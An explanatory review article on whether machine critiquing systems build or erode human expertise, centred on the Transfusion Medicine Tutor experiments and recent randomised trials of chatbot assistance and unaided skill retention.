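# Whether Machine Critiquing Builds or Erodes Human Expertise

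## What critiquing systems are and how a change in expertise is measured

A critiquing system, or critic, is a computer program that comments on the faults in a person's proposed solution to a problem. For example, a doctor settles on a diagnosis, or an architect draws a plan, and the program points out what looks wrong with it. Researchers developed critics in the 1980s as an alternative to expert systems, which took a description of a problem and returned a complete answer. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) traces the word "critic" in this sense to Miller in 1986. Today a general-purpose chatbot can fill either role, since a user can ask it for an answer or paste in a draft and ask for objections.

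The choice may matter for human expertise, because people mostly acquire skills by practising them. A tool that supplies the answer takes over some of that practice. A critic leaves the first attempt to the person and then adds a correction, so its users might grow more skilled over months and years. But they might instead become less skilled, if knowing that the program will catch their mistakes leads them to stop checking for mistakes themselves. The effect also matters for human oversight of machines, because years of working with a machine could strengthen or weaken a supervisor's oversight competence, meaning the ability to judge the machine's output, to overrule it when it is wrong and to do the task without it.

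### Critics and machine-first aids

*Using Critics to Empower Users* (Fischer, Lemke, Mastaglio and Morch, 1990) described critiquing as a division of labour in which the person generates and revises solutions and the computer analyses them. One of its examples was JANUS, a program for designing kitchens. The designer places appliances on an on-screen floor plan. If the stove is beside a door, or the sink is away from a window, JANUS displays a message stating the rule that the layout breaks. It does not change the layout itself, so the designer decides whether to move the appliance.

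According to Irandoust, a critic differs from an expert system in that it receives the person's own solution as well as a description of the problem. This avoids two difficulties with expert systems. They need a fully specified problem, which design work and military planning rarely provide, and they leave users to accept or reject a solution that they had no part in making and may not understand. A critic can also be useful with far less knowledge than an expert system. For example, a program with a few rules about stoves can catch a badly placed one even if it couldn't design a good kitchen.

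Irandoust also describes two ways of producing the comments. An analytical critic checks the proposal against stored rules, as JANUS does. A differential critic works out its own solution and reports where the person's solution differs. This distinction matters for learning because a differential critic that spells out every difference gives the person most of its solution, although only after they have made an attempt.

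A machine-first aid gives its answer, or marks what to look at, before the person has formed a view. In a human-first arrangement, the person commits to a proposal before the machine comments. Critics belong in human-first arrangements, but these arrangements don't require a critic. For example, a hospital could hide a program's diagnosis until the doctor has written one down.

Much real software falls between these extremes. Overjet's dental program, which US regulators cleared in September 2023, helps dentists find periapical radiolucencies, dark areas around the tip of a tooth's root that can indicate infection. The clearance record, which Innolitics reproduces, classes it as a "concurrent read" device, meaning that the dentist can see its marks while still examining the X-ray. Under the clearance, the dentist still does the full review and makes the clinical judgement, but the program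 has done part of the searching before the dentist finishes looking, and in that respect it is a machine-first aid. Colonoscopy software that flags possible polyps on the live picture also falls between the extremes.

Some other medical programs are closer to critics. According to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, US regulators in 2017 authorised QuantX as the first computer-assisted diagnosis program intended as a "second reader" for breast MRI. A second reader adds its opinion to the doctor's reading, which is roughly the order in which a critic works. But programs of this class analyse the image, or sometimes a region the doctor has picked out. They lack the input that defines a critic, which is the doctor's conclusion.

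Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts such designs on a scale that runs from delivering answers, through hints and feedback, to evaluating the person's own attempt. Fan cautions that the design does not determine who does the thinking at any point on the scale. A person may click through hints passively or check a ready-made answer line by line. Similarly, someone who types in a careless first attempt just to trigger the comments is using a critic almost as a source of answers. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading, and Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, gives recall, synthesis, detection and ranking as examples of what clinicians can offload. Because people can use the same program in different ways, a study of critics has to record how they used it as well as which program they had.

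### Better products or better designers

Fischer and his co-authors distinguished performance critics, which are meant to improve the product, such as a kitchen design or a treatment plan, from educational critics, which are meant to improve the work a person later does without the program. The Transfusion Medicine Tutor, which taught students to identify antibodies in blood, is an educational critic.

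Most workplaces would install a critic to improve the product. The 1990 paper claimed only that learning "can occur as a byproduct" of using such performance critics. This hypothesis is testable. It predicts that people who work for a long time with a critic not designed to teach will still get better at doing the task without it.

A critic does not by definition teach its users, though the older literature can give that impression. Irandoust observes that researchers generally defined critiquing by its expected or observed effects, including learning, rather than by its inherent characteristics. She thinks such claims hold up to a certain extent, but she stresses that people do not take criticism from a computer badly, partly because it stays private. People may therefore be willing to keep a critic switched on, but this does not show that they will remember its comments a month later.

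### Why assisted scores say nothing about skill

When someone works with a tool, the quality of the result depends on both the person and the tool. A weak designer with a good critic and a strong designer with no critic may design equally good kitchens. Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, distinguishes effects "with" a computer, which are improvements in performance while the person is using it, from effects "of" a computer, which are the lasting and general changes in the person that result from using it.

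Fan writes K0 for a person's unaided ability before a period of using a tool and K1 for their unaided ability afterward. The change in expertise is K1 minus K0, so the person's score while using the tool is not part of the calculation.

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that scores during practice are a poor guide to what people retain. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review the evidence in *Learning Versus Performance*, using "performance" for what an observer can measure during or just after practice and "learning" for relatively permanent change. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, two groups studied lists of words until they could recall every word. One group then stopped, while the other continued for the same number of trials again. Both groups had perfect scores when the first group stopped, but the group that continued recalled more on tests up to 28 days later. In a 1969 experiment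 by Stelmach, people practised climbing a ladder with either plenty of rest or little. The group with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up by a later test.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning. This gives some reason to expect more from a critic than from a machine-first aid, since a critic lets people make their own errors before it responds. But the evidence is indirect, because word lists and ladders are very different from diagnosis, and neither experiment involved a machine's comments.

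Since learning means lasting change, testing K1 at the end of a training course is not enough to measure it. Pan and Bjork (2020) name two things that learning should support, retention and transfer. Retention is the maintenance of knowledge and skills over weeks, months or years, and researchers test it by measuring unaided performance after a delay of days or longer. A former JANUS user who can still lay out a sound kitchen two months after losing access to the program shows retention. Transfer is the ability to use the knowledge in situations unlike those of the training. The same designer would show transfer by laying out a ship's galley, where many of the rules about doors and windows no longer apply.

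### What can happen when the critic goes off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of trainees each score 50 out of 100 on an unaided test, so K0 is 50 for both. One group works for six months with a tool and scores 80 while it is running. The other group does the same work without it. Then everyone takes a second unaided test, on which the group that never had the tool scores 60. The assisted score of 80 is compatible with any of these results for the tool group:

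| K1 of the tool group | K1 minus K0 | Compared with the group that had no tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +20 | 10 points higher | The gain stays |
| 60 | +10 | Equal | The gain vanishes |
| 55 | +5 | 5 points lower | Dependence, although ability grew |
| 45 | −5 | 15 points lower | Dependence, and ability shrank |

With a K1 of 45, the trainees' work improved by 30 points while they used the tool, but their unaided ability fell by 5 points. A manager who saw only the finished work would have missed that decline.

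Trainees who score 55 are dependent on the tool, meaning that they perform worse unaided than comparable people who never had it. They gained 5 points over six months, but people who worked without the tool gained 10, so the tool held the trainees back. Without that comparison group, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the tool look helpful.

When a critic is switched off, its users may keep their gain in performance, lose it, or perform worse than people who never had the critic. Losing the gain need not be a serious concern, since spectacles also help only while they are worn. But it does mean that users learned no more with the critic than they would have from ordinary practice, and that they have no extra skill to fall back on when it fails or gives bad advice.

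Studies of AI assistance, most of it not from critiquing systems, have found all three outcomes. Fan reports a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which students with access to an AI assistant did better on a later unaided test and kept most of that advantage a week later. In the same trial, students who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once it was removed. The students chose how to use it, so differences in ability or motivation may explain part of the contrast. In a school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues, pupils who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot scored below pupils who had had no AI. The same kind of technology can evidently lead to any of the three outcomes, so the design of the assistance deserves study.

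### Losing a skill and never forming one

A low K1 can result from deskilling, the loss of a skill that a person once had, or from never-skilling, the failure to form a skill because a tool did the work during training. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* (Natali et al., 2025) draws much the same distinction, between the erosion of medical expertise and "upskilling inhibition", a reduction in the opportunities to acquire it.

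Losing a skill and never forming it require different comparisons. If an experienced doctor's unaided score falls from 80 (K0) to 65 (K1), the doctor has lost skill. To attribute the loss to the tool, a researcher still needs a comparison with similar doctors who did not use it, because skills can also fade for other reasons, such as several months with few relevant cases. A trainee who never formed the skill has a low K0 and a low K1, so a researcher can detect the missing skill only by comparing the trainee with others who learned without the tool.

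Never-skilling can affect senior doctors too. Greengrass argues that a doctor with decades of experience is close to a novice when faced with an unfamiliar disease pattern, and may never learn to recognise it if a program names it first. Because one unaided test may not distinguish a lost skill from one that never formed, Greengrass suggests looking at how quickly the doctor improves with practice. People relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, so a deskilled doctor should improve faster than a never-skilled one. This inference rests on general research into memory, and its use for sorting clinicians who work with AI is still a prediction.

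The basic way to measure a change in expertise is the withdrawal test, which compares people's performance before, during and after they use a tool, ideally alongside a control group. The test is demanding for employers, who have to take a helpful tool away from people for long enough to see how they manage. Ordinary usage records cannot replace it. Fan points to the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with an AI assistant. The index covers people's tasks, how they work with the assistant and the results, but contains neither K0 nor K1 for anyone. The controlled studies that do measure unaided ability typically have between a few dozen and about a thousand participants, most of them students or other novices.

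## The transfusion medicine studies of a critic used as a tutor

The Transfusion Medicine Tutor (TMT) is an educational critic for students of medical technology, who go on to run tests in hospital laboratories. A group at Ohio State University developed it in the early 1990s. Researchers had long been designing computer tutors, but Obradovich (1996), in *The Transfusion Medicine Tutor*, noted that there was very little rigorous data on how such systems affected their users. The TMT trials provide some of this data because the group tested its students with the critic turned off.

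In the main experiment, students who had trained with TMT solved nearly all the test cases without its comments, while most students who had trained with a passive version of the program failed them. However, the successful students had also worked with a human instructor and a paper checklist, so it is hard to tell how much of their skill came from the critic.

### How a laboratory identifies an antibody

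Red blood cells carry antigens, which are sugars and proteins on the cell surface that differ from person to person. The A and B of the familiar blood groups are two of many. If a patient receives cells with an antigen their own cells lack, their immune system may produce an antibody against it, called an alloantibody. Pregnancy can have the same effect. Manduzio (2024), in *Alloantibody Identification*, gives rates of 2% to 6% from recent studies. The antibody can destroy donated cells that carry the antigen, so before a transfusion the laboratory must identify the patient's alloantibodies and find blood without the matching antigens. Each antibody is named after its antigen, so anti-s attacks cells that carry the s antigen, and anti-S attacks cells that carry S, a different antigen.

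To find the antibodies, a technologist mixes the patient's plasma, the liquid part of the blood, with red cells whose antigens are known and looks for clumping, which is graded from 0 (none) to 4+. In the routine Manduzio describes, the technologist starts with three test cells and, if any of them reacts, moves on to a panel of 11. All of these cells are group O, so they lack the A and B antigens, and any reaction must come from an antibody other than anti-A or anti-B.

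The technologist reasons mostly by elimination. If the plasma does not react with a test cell that carries an antigen, the patient probably lacks the antibody to that antigen, and the technologist rules it out. The table below shows an invented panel, cut down to six cells and three antigens. A plus sign means the cell carries the antigen.

| Test cell | Fya | S | s | Reaction with the patient's plasma |
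|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0 | + | 3+ |
| 2 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | + | + | + | 3+ |
| 4 | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| 5 | + | 0 | + | 3+ |
| 6 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 |

A student might rule out anti-S because cells 2 and 6 carry S and did not react, and anti-s because cell 4 carries s and did not react. That would leave anti-Fya, which fits the results because the plasma reacted with all three cells that carry Fya and with none of the three that lack it. The pattern also satisfies the "Rule of Three", a standard check that requires three reactive cells with the antigen and three non-reactive cells without it.

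But suppose the patient has both anti-Fya and a weak anti-s. The student's mistake was to rely on cell 4. The cell's donor inherited the S version of a gene from one parent and the s version from the other, so the cell is heterozygous and has less s antigen than a homozygous cell, whose donor inherited the s version from both parents. A weak anti-s may clump homozygous cells but have no visible effect on heterozygous ones, which technologists call dosage. The protocol in Manduzio's article therefore requires at least two non-reactive homozygous cells before anyone crosses out anti-s.

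Cells 1 and 5 are homozygous for s, and the patient's anti-s reacts with them. But both cells also carry Fya, so the student attributes their reactions to anti-Fya. One antibody can mask another in this way. If the laboratory then issued blood that lacked Fya but carried s, the anti-s could destroy the donated cells.

To uncover the anti-s, the student can either test a cell that is homozygous for s and lacks Fya or treat the panel with an enzyme such as ficin. Ficin destroys the Fya antigen, so any remaining reactions must have another cause. But a treated cell cannot react with anti-Fya, so it is also a mistake to rule out anti-Fya because a treated cell did not react.

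Real cases are harder than this one. The panels in Manduzio's article list 19 antigens, and a patient may have several antibodies at once. Test results can also be unreliable. Each extra test takes time and money, so the technologist has to choose which ones are worth running.

TMT would catch the mistake with cell 4 as the student made it, because students mark each antibody on the screen as "ruled out", "unlikely", "possible", "likely" or "confirmed", and the program compares their marks with a model of expert performance. *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) reproduces the message that appears when a student rules out anti-s on a heterozygous cell. It explains that the cell has both the S and s antigens, so it may react more weakly than a homozygous cell, or not at all, even when anti-s is present. The message explains why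 that step was wrong but not whether this patient has anti-s, which the student still has to determine using another cell.

### From a critic for technologists to a tutor

TMT is an offshoot of the Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA), a performance critic for working technologists. AIDA checked for four kinds of error: drawing a wrong inference, as the student did with cell 4; missing an inference that the data allowed, such as ruling out anti-S; answering before collecting enough independent evidence, for example without checking whether the patient's own cells carry the antigen; and giving an answer inconsistent with some of the test results. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues gave four cases to two groups of technologists, one with the critic and one with no computer support. The group with the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses,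 and the reductions in error ranged from 30% to 62% across the four cases. This group also showed a trend towards better results on a case for which the program's knowledge was not fully adequate. Guerlain and colleagues attributed this to the division of labour, since people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) also compared the critic, which commented while technologists did the analysis themselves, with a version of the program that completed parts of the analysis on request. In this pilot study, 32 certified technologists made 29% more errors with the version that did part of the work for them. The study was small, but it suggests that even certified staff are worse at checking a machine's work than at doing the work themselves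 with a critic running.

The group recorded only assisted scores in both studies. To find out whether technologists also learned from AIDA as a byproduct, as Fischer and his co-authors thought possible, the group would have had to test them on another set of cases with the critic off.

TMT kept the method of commenting on people's work and used it to teach. The version Miller and colleagues describe had 30 patient cases, each usually taking a student 5 to 20 minutes. Students chose which tests to look at from a menu, just as a technologist must decide which tests to run. To build the expert model, the group had studied how experts reason, where students go wrong and how human tutors teach the subject one to one. Much of what they found was missing from the textbooks.

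Some comments concern the final answer rather than the steps towards it. A student can follow the normal procedure and still reach a very unlikely answer, such as an antibody that rarely occurs alone in patients of that type. One expert the group consulted called these answers "unicorns" and advised students who reached one to go back and check more closely. TMT includes cases in which practising technologists had wrongly accepted unicorns, and it warns students who do the same.

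Miller and colleagues thought that pointing out errors was not enough, because students also had to learn better strategies. In particular, they wanted students to form a hypothesis from the first few results and to use it in choosing the next tests. For this they added a function called "Show Interpretation", meant for more advanced students. It works in three steps:

1. A message asks the student to mark as many antigens as possible as likely, possible or ruled out.
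2. The student presses a button to see the computer's interpretation of the same results.
3. Arrows appear, but only under the antigens for which the student has not drawn the appropriate conclusion. The student can then open a message that explains the reasoning.

In one example, the screening cells point to two antibodies, anti-Lea and anti-Fya, because one reaction appears early in the test and the other only later. A student who had marked anti-Lea as likely but overlooked anti-Fya would see a single arrow, under Fya.

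Here TMT acts as a differential critic. The designers wanted students to form their own conclusions first. They also wanted the correction to arrive while the student was still thinking about those results, because they believed it would have much more effect then than in a summary at the end. TMT marked only the gaps so that students didn't have to read what they already knew. The belief about timing was a design assumption in 1993, and a separate body of research examines when feedback works best.

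However, students can ask for the computer's interpretation at any time, even though the instructions tell them to try first. A student who pressed the button with a blank sheet would get arrows under everything they had failed to mark, so the program would in effect be a machine-first aid.

### A disappointing first trial

Students liked TMT from the start. Miller and colleagues watched two classes at Ohio State use it and collected remarks such as "It's fun" and "I like that summary." The instructor also liked it, partly because the screen showed how the students were thinking, and had been surprised by how many of them made mistakes with ideas as basic as ruling out on non-reacting cells. Miller and colleagues cautioned that these reactions did not prove that the program taught anything.

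The group evaluated an early version of TMT that consisted only of complete cases, and the results were disappointing. Many students seemed overwhelmed by the amount of material, even though they had already covered it in their courses. The designers responded by adding five lessons. The first four taught parts of the task separately, and students did not work on complete cases until the fifth.

The designers also came to doubt that only reacting to errors was the most efficient or effective way for a program to teach, at least for students with so many difficulties. They therefore wrote a checklist that let students see, before making a mistake, the goals built into the expert model and some of the key knowledge needed to reach them.

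This episode suggests that critics in general need a proposal that is good enough to criticise. A technologist who makes one slip in a long analysis gets one relevant comment, but a beginner who does not know where to start will make mistakes at nearly every step, and a stream of separate corrections may never add up to a method. AIDA's users were working technologists and had less of this problem. TMT's designers had to add some direct instruction before criticism became useful, so they went on to test a combination of criticism and instruction.

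### The 1996 experiment

The researchers recruited 30 paid volunteers, all third-year students in the medical technology programme of another university, whose staff had played no part in developing TMT. The students had finished their lectures and laboratory classes on the subject but had not yet begun clinical placements. The researchers randomly assigned half to the tutored group and half to a control group.

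Each student first worked through a training case to learn the controls, then solved a pretest case with the critic off. The students then took five lessons, with the same practice cases and quizzes for both groups. Afterward, each student solved two posttest cases, again with the critic off and without the summaries that had ended the practice cases.

The pretest and the first posttest were a matched pair. Each looked like a case of one antibody, but two other antibodies were producing the pattern. The researchers randomised which of the pair each student saw first, so that a difference in difficulty would not be mistaken for learning. In the second posttest, which was the same for everyone, one antibody masked another.

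During the lessons, students in the tutored group saw TMT's messages as soon as they made an error. In the first lesson, the researchers had them make a mistake on purpose so they would know what a message looked like. These students also had the paper checklist and could ask a human instructor for help. The control group had no immediate messages, checklist or instructor. At the end of each subtask or case, they saw a summary that compared their answers with the correct ones and described how an expert would have solved the problem. The tutored group could see these summaries too.

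The table shows how many of the 15 students in each group gave a wrong answer.

| Group | Pretest | First posttest | Second posttest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Control | 14 | 11 | 11 |

If the training had made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the first posttest would occur by chance in about one in 800 random assignments, and a gap as large as the one on the second would be even rarer. In the control group, only three students went from wrong to right on the matched cases, too few to be sure that the group improved at all. Obradovich puts the lower end of the tutored group's posttest range at 80% correct rather than 87%, a difference of one student that doesn't affect the outcome.

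The starting score of zero does not mean that the students knew nothing, because the case was a trap and only a fully correct answer counted. To see which parts of the reasoning had changed, the researchers used the computer logs for the matched pair of cases to count the students who made each type of error at least once.

| Error | Tutored, before and after | Control, before and after | Clear difference afterwards? |
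|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ruled out an antibody that was present | 7 → 2 | 5 → 4 | No |
| Failed to rule out an antibody when the data allowed it | 13 → 5 | 13 → 11 | Yes |
| Did not test the patient's own cells for the antigen | 9 → 1 | 8 → 8 | Yes |
| Did not satisfy the Rule of Three | 7 → 1 | 6 → 6 | Yes |
| Left a negative reaction unexplained | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | No |
| Left a positive reaction unexplained | 14 → 2 | 11 → 8 | Yes |

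Few students had left negative reactions unexplained in the pretest, so there was little room to improve on that error. Wrongful ruling out is more interesting, because it is the mistake in the anti-s example and the one that TMT's messages seem best suited to correct. The number of tutored students who made it fell from 7 to 2, but 4 control students still made it, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance. A group of 15 is too small to show whether the messages worked on this error.

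In a questionnaire after the lessons, all 30 students said that they would recommend the program and that it would be useful for studying. In the control group, 13 of the 15 students agreed that they had learned a great deal, 9 of them strongly. In the tutored group, 14 agreed, 6 of them strongly. Yet 11 of the 15 control students had got each of the posttest cases wrong. Obradovich and colleagues (1996) concluded in *The transfusion medicine tutor: Using expert systems technology* that developers should evaluate such systems with objective measures of performance, since the students' opinions did not differ between the two versions. The same caution applies to any survey in which people report that working with a machine has made them better at their jobs.

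### How much of the gain came from the critic

The experiment gives good evidence that the whole package worked. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the tutored students were already more able, and the pretest scores were almost identical. The program's comments were off during the posttests, so the critic was not correcting answers as the students worked.

The evidence for the critic itself is much weaker. The tutored students had the immediate comments, the checklist and the instructor, and the control students had none of them. The researchers acknowledged that they could not say how much each had contributed. They described the tutored condition as an attempt at a best case for teaching, which is a reasonable thing to test first. But the project had also planned to study how much additional learning results from the tutoring functions and which features of TMT influence learning,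 according to the US National Institutes of Health record of its grant (NIH, 1995). The experiment could not answer either question because the tutored students received all three kinds of help together.

The checklist is the most troublesome of the three because the tutored students could keep it during the posttests, so their scores were not fully unaided. The program had stopped commenting, but they still had the steps of the procedure on paper, while the control students had to rely on memory.

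The pattern of errors fits this explanation fairly well. Of the four errors that clearly fell, three are skipped steps, such as forgetting to test the patient's own cells or to apply the Rule of Three, which a paper reminder is well suited to prevent. The fourth, an unexplained positive reaction, also comes from skipping a check at the end. The error that depends most on knowing why a particular cell is unreliable showed no clear difference. The researchers read the same figures more favourably, as a sign that the tutoring worked both for errors the computer could detect during a case and for those it detected in the final answer. Either reading is possible. Some of the gap might have closed if the control students had been given the checklist, and nothing else, for the posttests.

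The comparison may also understate the value of criticism, because the control students received it too, in a summary at the end of each case that showed where their answers differed from the correct ones. Both groups attempted every problem before receiving comments, so the experiment mostly compares immediate criticism plus extra help with delayed criticism. It cannot show how a critic compares with ordinary practice or with a machine-first aid, because no group practised without comments and none saw the computer's answer first.

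The control group may have done poorly because the critiques came late or because students paid little attention to them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. These students had a full description of expert performance on every case, and most of them still fell into the same kind of trap afterwards. But such a description is easy to skim, and they had no instructor to make them go through it.

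The posttests also came directly after the fifth lesson, with no later test, so by the definitions used earlier, the experiment did not measure retention, and it measured little transfer. The second posttest presented a different problem from the matched pair, and 14 of the 15 tutored students solved it, so they had learned more than the answer to one type of case. But the task and the screens were the same. Nobody knows how the two groups would have compared a month later, when the tutored students might have forgotten the procedure, or in a real laboratory with different equipment.

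Finally, the participants were students at the start of their training, and they used TMT for a short course. The experiment therefore studied how people acquire a skill. It does not show whether an experienced technologist who used a critic for years would become more skilled or start to rely on its corrections.

### The students who had no instructor

Teachers asked for a version of TMT that students could use on their own, and the group ran a second study to see whether this would work. According to Obradovich, 36 students used the program with all its tutoring functions on and no instructor. Seven of them (19%) were correct on a pretest, and about 30 (83% to 86%) were correct on the posttests.

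*Successful Use of an Expert System to Teach Diagnostic Reasoning* (Smith, Obradovich and colleagues, 1998) reports an improvement of 64% to 66%, compared with 87% to 93% when an instructor was present. This gap of more than 20 percentage points is a poor measure of the instructor's effect, because the students in the second study, who had no instructor, started from a higher level and so had less room to improve. Their final scores were only a few points below those of the tutored group in the first study. Even this small difference may have nothing to do with the instructor, since students were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

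The second study partly answers the objection to the first. Students can make most of the gain without an instructor, so the instructor is unlikely to have been the main cause. These students also did much better than the first study's control group, who got only 27% correct at the end. A gap of more than 50 points would be hard to explain by differences in the students alone.

But the second study only compared the same students before and after training, and no group worked through the same material without the critic's comments. The lessons, the practice and any reminders on paper could all have contributed to the increase, so the study cannot isolate the critic's effect. To do that, the researchers would have had to vary the comments and the checklist separately and then remove both for the posttest.

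The researchers tried to learn more about whether the program or the instructor had done the teaching by going through the computer logs and video recordings of each student in both studies and coding certain key behaviours. Such records can show whether a student corrected a mistake after a message from the program or after a word from the instructor, but not whether the student would have found the mistake alone or avoided it next time.

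After the two studies, the group sent TMT to seven sites for further testing. Instructors received a free copy in exchange for filling in questionnaires, as did their students. The questionnaires were a sensible way to find out whether other colleges could use the program, but they had little value as a test of learning, because students in the group's own experiment gave much the same questionnaire answers whether or not they had learned to solve the cases.

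## What learners miss when the machine answers first

In the main TMT experiment, no group saw the computer's answer first. More recent trials come closer to testing this, because a chatbot will give learners an answer before they have tried anything. The results vary, and this seems to depend on whether the chatbot did the work that the later test required. However, much of the evidence for this comes from comparing people who chose to use the chatbot in different ways, and they may have differed from the start.

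### What a first attempt exercises

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues asked adults to solve problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Someone who tries this alone has to recall how to subtract fractions, decide which step to do first and commit to an answer. When the correct answer appears, they find out whether they were right.

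Suppose a learner works out (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 by subtracting the tops and bottoms of the fractions separately, so that 7/8 − 1/2 becomes 6/6, or 1. They get 5/6, but the correct answer is 5/16. When they see the mismatch, they learn that something they believed about fractions is false. If an assistant had shown them the solution at the start, they could easily have followed that 1/2 is 4/8, 7/8 − 4/8 is 3/8, and 3/8 × 5/6 is 5/16. They would have had no reason to notice their false belief and might have made the same mistake on the next problem.

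Recalling something strengthens memory more than rereading it, an effect known as retrieval practice. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Roediger and Karpicke had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled slightly more. After a week, they recalled 42% of it, while those who had practised recalling it remembered 56%. Most trials of AI assistance test people within minutes, so they could miss a benefit that appears later.

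People also remember material better if they produce it than if they read it (the generation effect). For example, someone who completes "hot – c___" tends to remember "cold" better than someone who sees both words. A wrong answer can help too, as long as a correction follows. These findings fit the earlier evidence that harder practice often produces more learning, a pattern psychologists call "desirable difficulties". By that reasoning, as Fan points out, an assistant that removes the effort also removes some of the learning.

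In research on productive failure, students have to choose a method themselves because they tackle a problem before being taught how to solve it. Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis, *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 53 studies that compared this order with teaching first. Students who tried the problem first did better by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile of the other group. But among children in the second to fifth grades, the results favoured teaching first. An attempt seems to teach little if the learner doesn't know enough to make a meaningful one, as with the beginners who struggled with the first version of TMT.

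### Trials in which a chatbot could supply the answers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students mathematics problems to practise on, then an exam with no aids. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. One practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with teachers' input and instructions to give hints rather than answers. The control group had only the textbook and their notes.

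Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, but Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that their exam scores were about the same as those of the control group, which used a textbook and notes. Because the tools were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that an assistant's design affects what students learn. It's less clear which part of GPT Tutor's design prevented the harm, because it had both the hints and the teachers' input.

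In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied adults learning something new for work: 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that saw their code and could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

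The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished both tasks, whereas four of the 26 programmers without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more. Their explanation fits the research on errors and correction, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment varied access to AI, not the number of errors. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the control group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and the researchers eventually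 moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants practised on 12 fraction problems and then solved three more as a test. During practice, one group had a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. It had been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning before the test. The second experiment repeated this with an added pretest, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows results on the test problems, excluding participants who failed the researchers' checks.

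| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that check by copying. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the remaining AI users. The second experiment excluded people based on the pretest instead, and the gap in test scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap is a better estimate for fractions, and it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

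The skip rates were meant to measure persistence. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping meant choosing not to try. The AI group skipped more often in all three experiments, although the difference in the second could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. The AI group may also have resented losing a useful tool halfway through. The control group lost a sidebar too in the second and third experiments, but it was less useful because it held only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips.

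The control group worked under something close to a simple human-first arrangement, with the correct solution in place of a critic's comments. Participants attempted each problem or skipped it, and if they submitted a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared on the same screen. The AI group would have seen the same corrections, but people who copied correct answers had no errors to correct. The experiments therefore come closer than most to comparing a machine-first aid with an attempt followed by correction, and the control group did better on the test. But the solution didn't show what was wrong with a person's reasoning, as a critic's comments would, so the value of such comments is unknown. Because the test came immediately, how long the difference lasts is also unknown.

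### Trials that found a gain or no clear loss

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI access helped students. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which computer labs could use AI. On a test taken without AI directly afterwards, students who had not had AI access got 56.3% of the questions right, and those who had scored 7.2 percentage points higher.

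A week later, the students took another unaided test without advance notice. The control group scored 50%, and the AI group's advantage had fallen to 3.9 points. If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. The AI group also wrote somewhat better unaided essays that week, but that result is similarly uncertain.

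Some of the immediate gain may reflect cheating, because students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out the rule-breakers reduces the effect from 0.28 standard deviations to between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identify them. The researchers found no violations in the second session.

Why did AI help these students when it hurt Liu's participants? One difference is that Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and rewarded them for good test scores, whereas Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible. Students with AI also spent about as long on the task as those without it, but shifted about 5% of their time from writing to reading and searching.

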